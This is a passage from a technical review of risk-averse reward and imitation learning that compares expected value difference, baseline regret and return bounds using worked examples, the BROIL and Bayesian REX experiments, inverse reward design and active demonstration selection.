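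An invented example shows why the two versions differ. It has two equally likely reward functions and no discounting. Under the first, each white cell gives a reward of −0.6 and each red cell −0.8. Under the second, white cells give 0 and red cells −1. The demonstrator crossed six white cells. The robot can take a detour through six white cells or a shortcut through three white cells and one red cell.

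| | White 0.6, red 0.8 | White free, red 1 | Worst return | Largest baseline regret | Largest EVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | −3.6 | 0 | −3.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut | −2.6 | −1 | −2.6 | 1 | 1 |

Returns are lowest when white cells carry a large penalty, and leaving quickly limits the total. But the demonstrator also incurs a large penalty under that reward, so that reward drops out of the tail of baseline regret. The tail then contains the rewards under which red is much worse than white, a risk the demonstrator never took. The return objective therefore favours the shortcut, while baseline regret favours the detour. EVD ranks the two routes equally, and the linear program would choose each with probability one half. With a slightly longer detour and the same demonstration, EVD would favour the shortcut.

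The grid experiment by Brown and colleagues shows that the reference value can change the policy in a task that wasn't built from a table of returns. They did not test EVD on the grid, and the experiment can't answer the question that Brown later asked. They deliberately chose no true reward and judged each policy across the posterior, so the experiment also doesn't show which policy is better.

By that measure, both versions of BROIL did much better than the modified LPAL and Maximum Entropy IRL, a standard method that ignores risk. LPAL always avoided red, but matching the demonstrator's feature counts sometimes made it wander instead of leaving. BROIL's lead is less impressive than it sounds, because BROIL finds the best possible combinations of average and CVaR for a given posterior, so no other policy can beat it when scored on that same posterior.

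Two details of the experiment limit what one can conclude from it. First, Brown and colleagues mention 2,000 samples, but the plots in the dissertation show about 300 rewards, which is how many would remain if they ran the sampler for 2,000 steps, discarded the first 500 and kept every fifth one after that. If that is what happened, the worst 5% consists of about 15 rewards. Second, the demonstrator's feature counts come from a single path that doesn't start in the top right, but the robot's return has to include starts from there, or its policy there wouldn't matter. So the reference value is not the return the demonstrator would have earned from the robot's starting cells.

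### Learning by trial instead of by linear program

A linear program needs a list of states and a known transition function, which a robot arm doesn't have. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapt BROIL to such tasks. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy, estimates how small changes to its parameters would affect the return, and moves the parameters in the best direction. Their version scores each run under every sampled reward, works out which rewards are in the tail, and gives the gradient for reward $i$ the weight

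$$p_i\left(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{reward } i \text{ is in the tail}]\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, the factor in brackets is 4.8 for a reward in the tail and 0.8 for any other. The demonstrator's return doesn't depend on the robot's policy, so it doesn't appear in the gradient and only helps to determine which rewards are in the tail. Javed and colleagues suggest that baseline regret might make the gradient estimates less noisy, but any such benefit would have to come from changing which rewards are in the tail.

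The derivation covers both losses, but the experiments use the return. In the TrashBot task, a simulated robot has to collect rubbish from a white area and stay out of a grey border. It learns its posterior from three pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair labeled. In the Reacher task, an arm has to reach a target, and the demonstrations never enter a region that sometimes lies in the way.

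| | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Steps at target | Steps in unknown region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-gradient BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |

Bayesian REX uses the same kind of posterior as policy-gradient BROIL but optimises only the average reward, while behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions. In the Atari game Boxing, policy-gradient BROIL averaged 23.9 points, and none of the five other methods averaged more than 1.7.

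The comparison with Bayesian REX is the most informative because the methods differ mainly in how much weight they give the tail. In TrashBot, standing in the white area earned about as much as picking up rubbish under the average reward. But many of the sampled rewards penalised white, so a cautious policy couldn't rely on standing there. These results support hedging against an uncertain reward, but they don't show whether to subtract the demonstrator's return, since none of the experiments subtracted it.

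The margins are also less certain than they appear in the table. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the best $\lambda$ of those they tried, and a robot that doesn't know the true reward couldn't pick it that way. The Reacher and Boxing results come from three training runs each, with large variation between episodes. In a second set of TrashBot results, given in an appendix and apparently from the same amount of training, the robot collected 9.2 pieces but spent 2.0 steps in the grey border instead of 0.1. Training also became unstable when $\lambda$ was close to zero. In a navigation task, the policy trained with $\lambda = 0$ had a worse average and a worse CVaR than the one trained with $\lambda = 0.2$, although $\lambda = 0$ is supposed to give the best CVaR.

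### Reference policies in preference learning

Developers of language models also learn rewards from comparisons, and there the argument for a reference policy is partly mathematical. A common model says that a person shown two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ prefers the first with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))}}$$

The comparison probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards. Adding an amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to a prompt $x$ leaves them unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal $c(x)$. Like a constant added to the reward of every state, $c(x)$ can change which policy the return objective selects. Subtracting the reward that a reference model earns on the same prompt cancels $c(x)$.

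The TrashBot posterior may have a similar problem. If every position counts as either white or grey, adding the same amount to both weights raises the return of all equal-length episodes equally. Comparisons between such episodes therefore can't determine that amount, although normalising the weights limits it.

EVD also cancels $c(x)$, but computing it requires the best response under each candidate reward, which may be unlike any response people have judged. Suppose people have compared a model's usual answer with a better one, but nobody has judged a third, very strange answer. Suppose also that two equally likely candidate rewards agree about the first two answers but disagree about the third.

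| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual answer | 1 | 1 |
| Better answer | 2 | 2 |
| Strange answer | −5 | 7 |

The better answer gains 1 over the usual answer under both candidates, and minimising the largest baseline regret always selects it. Minimising the largest EVD makes the model give the strange answer about 42% of the time, in case it is excellent. Its average reward is only half that of the better answer. This is the clearest case of an optimum that nobody would want as a standard. As with policy F, a high EVD justifies asking people about the strange answer, but not showing it to users.

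Developers often add a separate penalty when a language model moves away from a reference model. This penalty limits how much the model's behaviour changes, whereas subtracting the reference model's reward changes only which candidate rewards the optimiser guards against.

### When the demonstrator is poor

The obvious objection is that a poor demonstrator sets a low bar. Javed and colleagues reply that baseline regret doesn't merely reward imitation. With linear rewards, it is a sum over features:

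$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi, R) = \sum_j w_j \left(\Phi_j(\pi_E) - \Phi_j(\pi)\right)$$

If the robot encounters a feature exactly as often as the demonstrator does, uncertainty about that feature's weight adds nothing to the loss. If the posterior puts high probability on a feature being bad, the robot lowers its loss by encountering the feature less often than the demonstrator. The robot should therefore imitate the demonstrator on features whose weights are uncertain, and try to improve on the demonstrator where the weights are more certain. The paper argues for this but doesn't test it.

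The robot can outperform the demonstrator, as the reply says, but measuring loss against a demonstrator who performs unevenly across the possible rewards can still lead the robot to the wrong policy. The next table uses the example where the robot mixes policies A and B, changing only the demonstrator's returns and keeping the posterior fixed.

| Demonstrator's return ($R_1$, $R_2$) | Demonstrator's gap | Probability of following B | Smallest gain over the demonstrator | Largest EVD |
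|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3 | 5, 2 | 4/9 | 1.11 | 3.89 |
| 4, 0 | 8, 5 | 4/9 | 4.11 | 3.89 |
| 7, 0 | 5, 5 | 7/9 | 3.44 | 1.56 |
| 0, 3 | 12, 2 | 0 | 2.00 | 7.00 |

A demonstrator who is 3 points worse under both rewards leads to the same policy as the original one. A demonstrator who is 3 points worse only under $R_2$ leads to a better policy by EVD, because the demonstrator then falls short of the optimal return by the same amount under both rewards, which makes baseline regret and EVD agree. The last demonstrator makes the policy worse. Its return of 0 under $R_1$ is easy to beat, so the optimiser no longer limits losses under that reward and always follows A, which gives up 7 points there.

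The guaranteed minimum gain rises from 1.11 to 2, while the largest EVD rises from 3.89 to 7. Because the guarantee does not reflect this increase in EVD, an engineer who relies on a demonstrator should also report the EVD of the chosen policy.

The table leaves out how a poor demonstrator can damage the posterior when $\beta$ is too high and make the robot confident about the wrong features. Javed and colleagues' reply assumes that someone has ranked the demonstrations, so that the robot learns what is good from the ranking and not from the nurse's skill. Their Boxing agent learned from ranked games by a player that had barely begun training, and it still played far better than an agent that only copied the better games. But the Boxing agent was maximising the return, so nobody has yet shown the same for an agent that measures its loss against the weak player.

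## The case for bounding the return itself

A bound on EVD or baseline regret limits how much worse a policy can be than some other policy, but not how bad the outcome can be, which is what people worried about harm mainly want to know.

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether a robot should move patients who have just broken a hip. The robot can lift a patient in two ways, and the posterior contains two rewards that give different weights to pain.

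| | Pain hardly matters | Pain matters a great deal | Worst return | Largest EVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lift | 5 | −40 | −40 | 1 |
| Turning lift | 4 | −39 | −39 | 1 |

Neither lift is ever more than 1 point worse than the other, so if the nurse demonstrated the turning lift, neither is more than 1 point worse than hers. A hospital that saw only those bounds might think the robot was safe, but both lifts are very bad for the patient if pain matters. The worst return of −40 gives the hospital a reason not to use the robot for these patients at all.

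An engineer could get the same warning from EVD, but only by thinking to add the option of leaving the patient in bed. If that option earned 0 under both rewards, the largest EVD of the straight lift would rise to 40.

### A task with no demonstrator

In the first experiment of the BROIL paper, Brown and colleagues used the return objective because they had no demonstrations. The experiment models a factory whose machines have expensive parts, with four states for a machine's age. In each state the factory can replace the parts or do nothing, and both costs are uncertain. The replacement cost has a normal prior. The prior for the cost of doing nothing has a low average but a long tail of high costs, which gets longer as the machine ages.

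The researchers drew 2,000 sets of costs from these priors and set $\alpha$ to 0.99, so the tail held the worst 20. The best policy for average return alone never replaced the parts, while the best policy for CVaR alone always replaced them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that. Policies between these extremes gave up a little average return for a much better CVaR. Brown and colleagues warn that ignoring the average altogether could produce a driverless car that never merges onto a busy highway.

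Baseline regret needs a reference policy, which this task lacks. EVD instead uses the cheapest policy for each set of costs, which a program can find quickly because the task has only four states. An invented version with a single decision suggests that EVD might have led to a policy similar to the one from the return objective. Suppose replacing the parts always costs 10, while doing nothing costs 1 with probability 99% and 200 with probability 1%. Doing nothing is cheaper on average. At $\alpha = 0.99$, the best policy under the return objective always replaces the parts, and the best policy under EVD replaces them about 95% of the time. The two policies are close because the lowest achievable cost varies only from 1 to 10.

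### Bounds for Atari players

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) bounded the return in much larger tasks. Its method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns a reward posterior for an Atari game from 12 ranked demonstrations with the score hidden. A neural network first learns to reduce each screen to 64 features. The method then samples weights on these features that explain the rankings, using the same model of comparisons that developers use for language models.

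This model uses only the returns of the demonstrations, so sampling rewards doesn't require finding an optimal policy. The program drew 100,000 rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning would take more than 10 hours on a graphics processor to draw a single reward, because it has to train a new player for each one.

The researchers bounded a policy's return by averaging its feature totals over 100 games, computing its return under every sampled reward and taking the 5th percentile of those returns. This is a lower bound, so low values are bad. Brown also bounds the return, rather than the expected value difference, in chapter 6 of his dissertation.

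Both texts say only that other measures are possible and that the return is quick to compute. The time needed to find optimal returns is another plausible reason for not using EVD, though neither text gives it. At 10 hours per reward, even the 500 or so samples that Brown and Niekum used would take about seven months on one processor. The training might also miss the best policy, which would make the EVD too low.

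The program had already stored the feature totals of every demonstration, so subtracting a demonstrator's return to get baseline regret would have needed only one more dot product per reward. The extra computation therefore doesn't explain why the researchers passed over it. When they tested a rival method, an ensemble of five networks, they did subtract the return each network predicted for a weak player. In the game Beam Rider, the resulting bound was −304.0 for a strong player and −119.5 for the weak one, which is the wrong order. But the ensemble also estimated uncertainty differently, so this isn't a fair test of baseline regret.

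The main tests of Bayesian REX used four players saved at different stages of training and a fifth that never acted. The researchers included the idle player because learned rewards often favour survival, and in some games it survives for a very long time. For Breakout, the table also includes a player trained on the most probable reward.

| Game | Player | Average predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
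|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best of the four | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best of the four | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Seaquest | Best of the four | 55.8 | 25.3 | 887.6 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

The bound worked well in Beam Rider. The idle player had the highest average return but by far the lowest bound, and the bounds put the other four players in the right order. In Breakout, however, the player with the highest score had the lowest bound. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the posterior was based on little evidence that hitting the upper bricks was good.

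The bound failed on Seaquest, where it put the idle player far above everyone else although that player scored nothing. The idle player's games lasted 99,994 steps, compared with about 2,265 for the best of the four. Dividing the average predicted returns by these lengths gives 0.0247 per step for the idle player and 0.0246 for the best of the four, so the average learned reward amounted to little more than a count of steps. Subtracting a demonstrator's return would probably not have helped, because the idle player's return was above 842.5 under 95% of the sampled rewards, far more than an ordinary player could expect.

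More evidence did help. After the researchers added one ranked demonstration of idle play in Seaquest, the idle player's bound fell to −578.2. In Breakout, they added one game by the idle player and one by the high scorer, and the high scorer's bound rose to 289.1.

Episode length also distorted the results for human play in Space Invaders. A person who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing got a bound of 39.0, while one who shot only some of the aliens and scored 315 got 25.9. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each game, a constant extra reward at every step could no longer favour whoever survived longest, and the three highest scorers had the three highest bounds.

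### Behaviour doesn't say where zero is

The same kind of constant causes a more general problem for the return objective. Adding 10 to every return under $R_2$ changed its choice from A to B, and adding 3 changes it to C:

| Added under $R_2$ | Worst return of A | Worst return of B | Worst return of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | C |
| 10 | 5 | 12 | 8 | B |

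EVD still selects B in every row, and baseline regret still selects C.

If the task never ends, demonstrations can't show which row is right. Adding $c$ to the reward at every step raises the value of every action by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels in the softmax. With a discount factor of 0.95, a constant of 0.5 per step adds 10 to every return. The prior and the rule for normalising the weights then determine the offset, even if nobody intended this. If the task can end early, a constant changes how attractive it is to finish, so demonstrations carry some information about the constant.

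The Atari work shows how the prior can introduce an offset. Brown and colleagues required the lowest-ranked demonstration to have a return of at least zero under every sampled reward, so that the rewards would work well for training new players. They note that this shifts the range of returns. A positive bound in these games therefore doesn't mean that the player is safe.

### Shaping

A constant is the simplest case of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any bounded function $\psi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

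$$R'(s, s') = R(s) + \gamma\psi(s') - \psi(s)$$

In the patient lift, $\psi$ could be the patient's height above the bed. The robot then gets a bonus for raising the patient and pays it back for lowering him again, apart from the effect of discounting. Over a whole path, the additions are

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\psi(s_{t+1}) - \psi(s_t)\right) = -\psi(s_0)$$

because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except for the first state's. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, minus the average potential of the starting states. The value of every action in state $s$ changes by $-\psi(s)$, so the softmax gives the same probabilities as before. Setting $\psi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere gives the constant $c$.

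Two rewards in the posterior can have different potentials, which shift their returns by different amounts without changing how likely the demonstrations are. These shifts change the worst return but not EVD. They also don't change baseline regret if the demonstrator and the robot start from the same states. If they start from different states, the two starting potentials may not cancel.

Most of the experiments so far use rewards that depend only on the current state, which usually can't express any shaping except a constant. The problem is wider when a program learns rewards for transitions.

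### Choosing a reference before planning for the worst

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had to deal with the offset when they planned for the worst case in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their robot receives a reward function from its designer but treats it only as evidence of what the designer wants. The designer has tested the reward function on maps with grass, dirt and a target, and the robot later comes across lava. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour on the designer's maps, so the robot can't tell whether lava is dangerous.

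If $\tilde w$ are the weights that the designer wrote and $w^*$ the ones she really wants, the model is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ lists the feature counts of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ on the designer's maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a fixed amount to each feature on those maps doesn't change the posterior. It can change a worst-case plan, though, as they show with a choice between two actions.

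Suppose action 1 is better than action 2 by 5 points under one sampled reward and worse by 1 point under another. If the features of action 2 are all zero, action 2 earns 0 under both rewards and action 1 earns 5 and −1, so a cautious robot picks action 2. If the features of action 1 are all zero instead, action 1 earns 0 under both rewards and action 2 earns −5 and 1, so the robot picks action 1. The robot picks whichever action has all-zero features unless one action is better under every sampled reward.

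Their solution was to subtract a reference return under each sampled reward before looking for the worst case. They tried three:

- The return of the starting state, set to zero. A very uncertain robot then tries to stay where it is.
- The return of the average feature counts from the designer's maps. This is baseline regret with the robot on those maps as the demonstrator.
- The quantity $\log \int \exp(w^\top \phi(\xi))\, d\xi$, taken over every possible path $\xi$. This is a smoothed version of the largest return on any path, so it resembles the reference value in EVD.

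The feature counts from the designer's maps worked best. This preliminary test comes close to the comparison that Brown proposed three years later, but it was only used to choose a planning method. In the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot entered lava, which doesn't measure how much return the robot gave up by being careful. They think the feature counts did well because the new maps resembled the old ones, and they expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

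In most of their tests, the choice between assuming one worst reward for the whole path and a different one at each step mattered even more. The step-by-step version was more reliable because no single sample had to give the worst weight to every kind of terrain, but it is also more pessimistic. The researchers acknowledge that, along with lava, their cautious robot avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold.

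*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists two alternative ways to plan cautiously, maximising the worst-case reward and comparing with baseline features. The two-action example shows why a robot may need both.

### Fixing zero from outside

Someone who wants to bound the return can reply that the offset is arbitrary only if behaviour is the only evidence about the reward. In the machine-replacement task, the rewards are costs, and zero means that the factory loses nothing. Adding 10 to every return would misstate those costs.

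A hospital could supply similar information by fixing the value of two outcomes. Say that leaving the patient in bed is worth 0 and dropping him is worth −100, whatever else is uncertain. An engineer can then convert the return under any learned reward to this scale:

$$\tilde V^{\pi}_R = 100 \cdot \frac{V^{\pi}_R - V^{\text{bed}}_R}{V^{\text{bed}}_R - V^{\text{drop}}_R}$$

Like normalised EVD, the result doesn't depend on the reward's offset or scale. The formula requires a drop to be worse than staying in bed under every sampled reward. A lower bound of −40 then means that, with the stated probability, the lift does at most 40% as much harm as a drop. The hospital can decide whether that is acceptable without knowing how good the best lift would have been.

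The numerator is the policy's gain over leaving the patient in bed, so the anchored return is a rescaled baseline regret with the sign reversed. It still uses a reference value, but people only have to know that value, and the reference no longer has to be a good policy or one that anybody has demonstrated.

They may not know. If staying in bed could give the patient painful sores, some plausible rewards should count staying in bed as harm. Setting its value to 0 under all of them would make a robot that never lifts anyone look harmless. The hospital would need a different anchor, one whose value doesn't depend on what the robot is unsure about.

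## What each guarantee implies and what makes it fail

If a policy's EVD is at most $b$ under some reward, its return is at most $b$ below any demonstrator's under that reward, because no demonstrator can exceed the optimal return. The reverse doesn't hold, because a policy that copies a poor demonstrator exactly has zero baseline regret but an EVD equal to the demonstrator's gap $G$.

| Known under one reward | Shortfall from the best policy | Shortfall from the demonstrator | Return |
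|---|---|---|---|
| EVD is at most $b$ | at most $b$ | at most $b$ | at least $V^*_R - b$ |
| Baseline regret is at most $b$ | at most $b + G$ | at most $b$ | at least $V^{\pi_E}_R - b$ |
| Return is at least $c$ | at most $V^*_R - c$ | at most $V^{\pi_E}_R - c$ | at least $c$ |

As the broken-hip example showed, neither EVD nor baseline regret limits absolute harm by itself. But an EVD bound limits harm if the robot has an option worth at least 0 under every plausible reward, as leaving the patient in bed might be. The optimal return is then never below 0, so an EVD of at most $b$ means a return of at least $-b$.

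The first row of the table assumes that the robot could do whatever the nurse does. But a nurse can feel a patient tense up and change her grip, and a robot without a sense of touch can't. Her return may therefore exceed that of any policy the robot could follow, so the robot could have an EVD of zero and still do much worse than she does. Detecting this gap would require comparing the robot's return directly with hers.

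Under a posterior over rewards, a 90% bound on the robot's baseline regret against each rival policy does not give a 90% bound on its EVD, even though EVD under any one reward is the largest baseline regret against any possible policy. Suppose ten rewards are equally likely and the robot earns 0 under all of them. Ten rival policies each earn 10 under one reward, a different one for each rival, and 0 under the rest. Against any single rival, the 0.9-VaR of the robot's baseline regret is 0, since the robot earns less than that rival under only one reward in ten. But under every reward one of the rivals earns 10, so the robot's EVD is always 10. To get a 90% bound on EVD from ten separate comparisons, an engineer would need a 99% bound for each, so that the ten risks of 1% add up to no more than 10%.

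### A demonstrator who errs more often than β allows

Whether any of these bounds holds under the nurse's true reward depends on the posterior, and therefore on the rationality parameter $\beta$. Brown and Niekum tested this on their 9 by 9 grids with a demonstrator who took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random action otherwise. They computed the 0.95-VaR bound on EVD for several values of $\beta$, with 200 runs. At $\beta = 50$, the bound was often below the true EVD. For $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10, it was highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-count bound. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, so 50 is not an extreme choice.

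If the random action can be any of the four, it is sometimes the best one, so the demonstrator makes a mistake in about 15% of her steps. Suppose the mistaken action's value is 0.5 lower than the best action's. Under the true reward, the softmax with $\beta = 50$ makes this mistake $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times less likely than the best action. After a few such steps, the sampler will favor a false reward under which those actions were not mistakes. With $\beta = 10$, the factor is only about 150.

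No single $\beta$ describes this demonstrator. She takes the best action 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, a ratio of 17, regardless of how much value a mistake loses. The softmax gives the same ratio when $\beta$ times the value lost is $\ln 17$, or about 2.8, so $\beta$ would have to be 28 for mistakes that lose 0.1 and 2.8 for mistakes that lose 1. If large mistakes are as common as small ones, the engineer has to choose a $\beta$ low enough for the large ones.

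A wrong posterior can mislead an engineer about all three measures, but baseline regret still can't exceed $\|\Phi(\pi_E) - \Phi(\pi)\|_\infty$ under any normalised linear reward, by the inequality behind the feature-count bound. A robot whose feature counts stay close to the nurse's therefore can't do much worse than she does, even if $\beta$ is badly wrong. Its EVD can still be large, because EVD also includes the gap between the nurse's policy and the optimal one.

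An overconfident posterior also makes the test based on $S_\alpha$, which limits the difference between EVD and baseline regret, misleading. With a high $\beta$, nearly all of the nurse's actions look optimal under the sampled rewards, so her gap is close to zero under every sampled reward and $S_\alpha$ is small. The engineer would rightly conclude that the two objectives lead to similar policies on this posterior, but might also conclude that the nurse was a good demonstrator when her true gap is large.

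Setting $\beta$ too low is usually the safer mistake, because the robot then tends to ask for more demonstrations than it needs. Brown and Niekum left tuning $\beta$ to future work. They mention a 2014 method that learns $\beta$ from demonstrations of varying quality, but that method used many demonstrations.

### Features that the model leaves out

Suppose the nurse's true reward has a term that the robot's model lacks, and let $H(\pi)$ be the amount that this term adds to the return of policy $\pi$. Under the return objective, the model understates the loss by $-H(\pi)$. For baseline regret, the error is $H(\pi_E) - H(\pi)$, which is zero if the missing term affects the robot and the nurse equally. For EVD, the error lies between

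$$H(\hat\pi^*) - H(\pi) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H(\pi^*) - H(\pi)$$

where $\hat\pi^*$ is the best policy under the model's reward and $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the true one.

We can see the difference by adding a missing feature to the patient-lift example, in the case where progress matters most. The returns in that case were 5.00 for the fast lift, 4.60 for the nurse's and 4.05 for the gentle one. The table shows how much each measure understates the fast lift's loss.

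| Missing feature | Return objective | Baseline regret | EVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fast lift strains the spine, which costs 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Every lift frightens the patient, which costs 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| The gentle lift exercises the legs, which is worth 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |

In the last row, the EVD is wrong even though neither the fast lift nor the nurse's lift exercises the legs. This is because the gentle lift is actually the best policy, but the model doesn't identify it as the best. Baseline regret is wrong only where the robot and the nurse differ. This is a good reason to use the demonstrator as the reference when people suspect the model is incomplete, as long as the robot stays fairly close to what she does.

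A missing feature can also distort the posterior. If the nurse avoids the fast lift to protect the spine, the model may infer that she minds jolting. This happens to steer the robot away from the fast lift, but the model would not penalize a smooth lift that twists the spine badly.

### Rewards that are right on average

A model can include every feature and still predict the wrong reward in situations that are rare in its training data. Developers often check a learned reward by its average error on similar data, but a small average error does not guarantee a small EVD.

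Suppose people have rated 1,000 lifts, and the program has learned the rewards of 999 ordinary ones exactly. The best of these has a reward of 5. The program predicts a reward of 7 for the remaining, unusual lift, but its true reward is −5. The average error is 0.012, but a robot that optimises the learned reward will choose the unusual lift every time, and its EVD is 10.

A limit on the largest error would rule this out. If the learned reward is wrong by at most $e$ in every state, every policy's return is wrong by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policy under the learned reward has an EVD of at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$. With $e = 0.012$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 0.24. But a finite set of ratings rarely establishes such a limit, because the robot may reach states nobody has rated.

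Using the demonstrator as the reference makes the reference return easier to estimate, but not the robot's own return. If the data come from her own behaviour, a small average error means that the program can estimate her return fairly accurately. It can't do the same for the optimal return, which may depend on states she never visited. But all three measures include the robot's own return, and a small average error is little evidence that the estimate of that return is accurate unless the robot behaves much as she does. A reward posterior should help more, because it can leave the value of the unusual lift uncertain instead of fixing it at 7.

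### Choosing and checking on the same samples

Even if the posterior is correct, a bound is likely to be too low if the engineer computes it on the same samples used to choose the policy, as in hill climbing. The correction needed depends on how many policies the search could have picked.

With 500 samples, proving a 95% confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR required the 484th loss. This works for one policy fixed in advance. If the engineer picks the best of 1,000 policies, each bound has to fail with probability at most 0.05/1,000, so that the chance of any failure stays below 5%. By the exact binomial calculation, the engineer should then use the 493rd loss. For a search over all $6 \times 10^{48}$ deterministic policies in a 9 by 9 grid, even the largest of the 500 losses isn't enough. The engineer would need about 2,250 samples, and would have to take the largest loss among them. (This correction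 is pessimistic because similar policies have similar losses, but it holds whatever the search does.)

The linear program for CVaR has the same bias. For a fixed policy and a fixed $\sigma$, the objective on a random sample equals its true value on average. The program minimises over the policy and $\sigma$, and the average of a minimum is never higher than the minimum of the averages. The reported CVaR is therefore, on average, no higher than the lowest true CVaR of any policy, while the true CVaR of the returned policy is no lower than that minimum.

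With baseline regret, this bias appears as improvements over the demonstrator that aren't real. If the engineer knows the demonstrator's feature counts, copying her has zero loss on any sample. The program therefore departs from her only when doing so looks better on the sample, and some of these apparent gains will be due to luck.

With 500 fresh samples, the engineer can again use the 484th loss as the bound. Brown and Niekum do not describe drawing fresh samples after hill climbing, so the final bound from their search is not a 95% guarantee.

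Fresh samples from the posterior still can't show whether the posterior itself is wrong. The engineer needs other evidence to check that, such as demonstrations that the robot hasn't learned from. If the model predicts 1 mistake in 100 steps and the nurse appears to make 15, something is wrong with $\beta$ or with the features.

### Asking for demonstrations until the bound is low

A robot that stops asking for demonstrations once its EVD bound is low enough, as in the 2022 study of demonstration sufficiency, faces another selection problem because it checks the bound repeatedly. Suppose each bound has a 5% chance of being too low. If the robot checks after each of ten demonstrations, using independent samples each time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one bound is too low, and the robot may stop because of it. Setting $\delta$ to 0.005 at each check brings the total risk back to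 about 5%. If the prior and demonstrator model are right, the posterior needs no correction, because it is valid whatever made the robot stop.

A wrong $\beta$ is worse for a stopping rule than for a single evaluation, because when the bound is too low, the robot stops collecting the demonstrations that might have revealed the error.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) make the stopping condition explicit. They call a policy probably approximately correct (PAC) if its EVD is below $\varepsilon$ with posterior probability at least $1 - \delta$. Apart from ties at the boundary, this means that the VaR of EVD at level $1 - \delta$ is below $\varepsilon$. Their $\delta$ refers to the posterior probability of a high EVD, not to the sampling error of an estimate. They also ask which demonstrations would meet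 this condition fastest, and show how three earlier rules for choosing demonstrations can waste the expert's time.

ActiveVaR, which Brown, Cui and Niekum published in 2018, asks about the starting state with the highest VaR of EVD. The example against it has two states. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state, where one action earns 10 and the other −10. The robot doesn't know which action is which, so suppose it picks at random and earns 0 on average. Its EVD is $2 + 10\gamma$ from the first state and 10 from the second. With $\gamma = 0.9$ these are 11 and 10, so ActiveVaR asks about the first state. The answer lowers the average EVD over the two starting states from 10.5 to 9.5, while an answer about the second state would have lowered it to 1. (The paper gives the starting average as $6 + 10\gamma$, but its own terms add up to $6 + 5\gamma$,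 which is 10.5.)

EVD from a starting state includes the loss from every mistake the robot might make later, so a high value doesn't show where the risky decision is. The reference value doesn't cause this problem. Bajgar and colleagues suggest using the loss from a single action followed by optimal behaviour, $V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s, \pi(s))$. These one-step losses add up to EVD along a path. In the example, the loss is 2 in the first state and 10 in the second.

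The other two rules don't use EVD. Under one, from 2009, the robot asks about the state where it is least certain of the expert's action probabilities. It may ask about a state where one action earns 1 and the other earns either 5 or 7, even though the latter is clearly better. Under the other rule, from 2023, the robot requests whole trajectories from states where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. If a grid has a jail that no action can leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so the expert acts at random there and the robot keeps requesting trajectories from it forever.

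Bajgar and colleagues' rule, PAC-EIG, selects the demonstration expected to reveal most about whether each of the robot's actions is correct, nearly correct or wrong. They ran each rule with 16 random seeds in a 10 by 10 grid with two starting states. A version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero true regret by the 50th question, and also met the PAC condition with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$. The unweighted version did about as well as ActiveVaR, so the weighting seems to explain the improvement. In an 8 by 8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, ActiveVaR did about as well as the new rules. Bajgar and colleagues call ActiveVaR a strong option despite their example.

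They also prove that PAC-EIG reaches the PAC condition after an expected number of demonstrations of at most

$$\frac{4\,h_{\max}\,|A|^2(|A|-1)^3\,|S|}{\delta\left(1 - e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}$$

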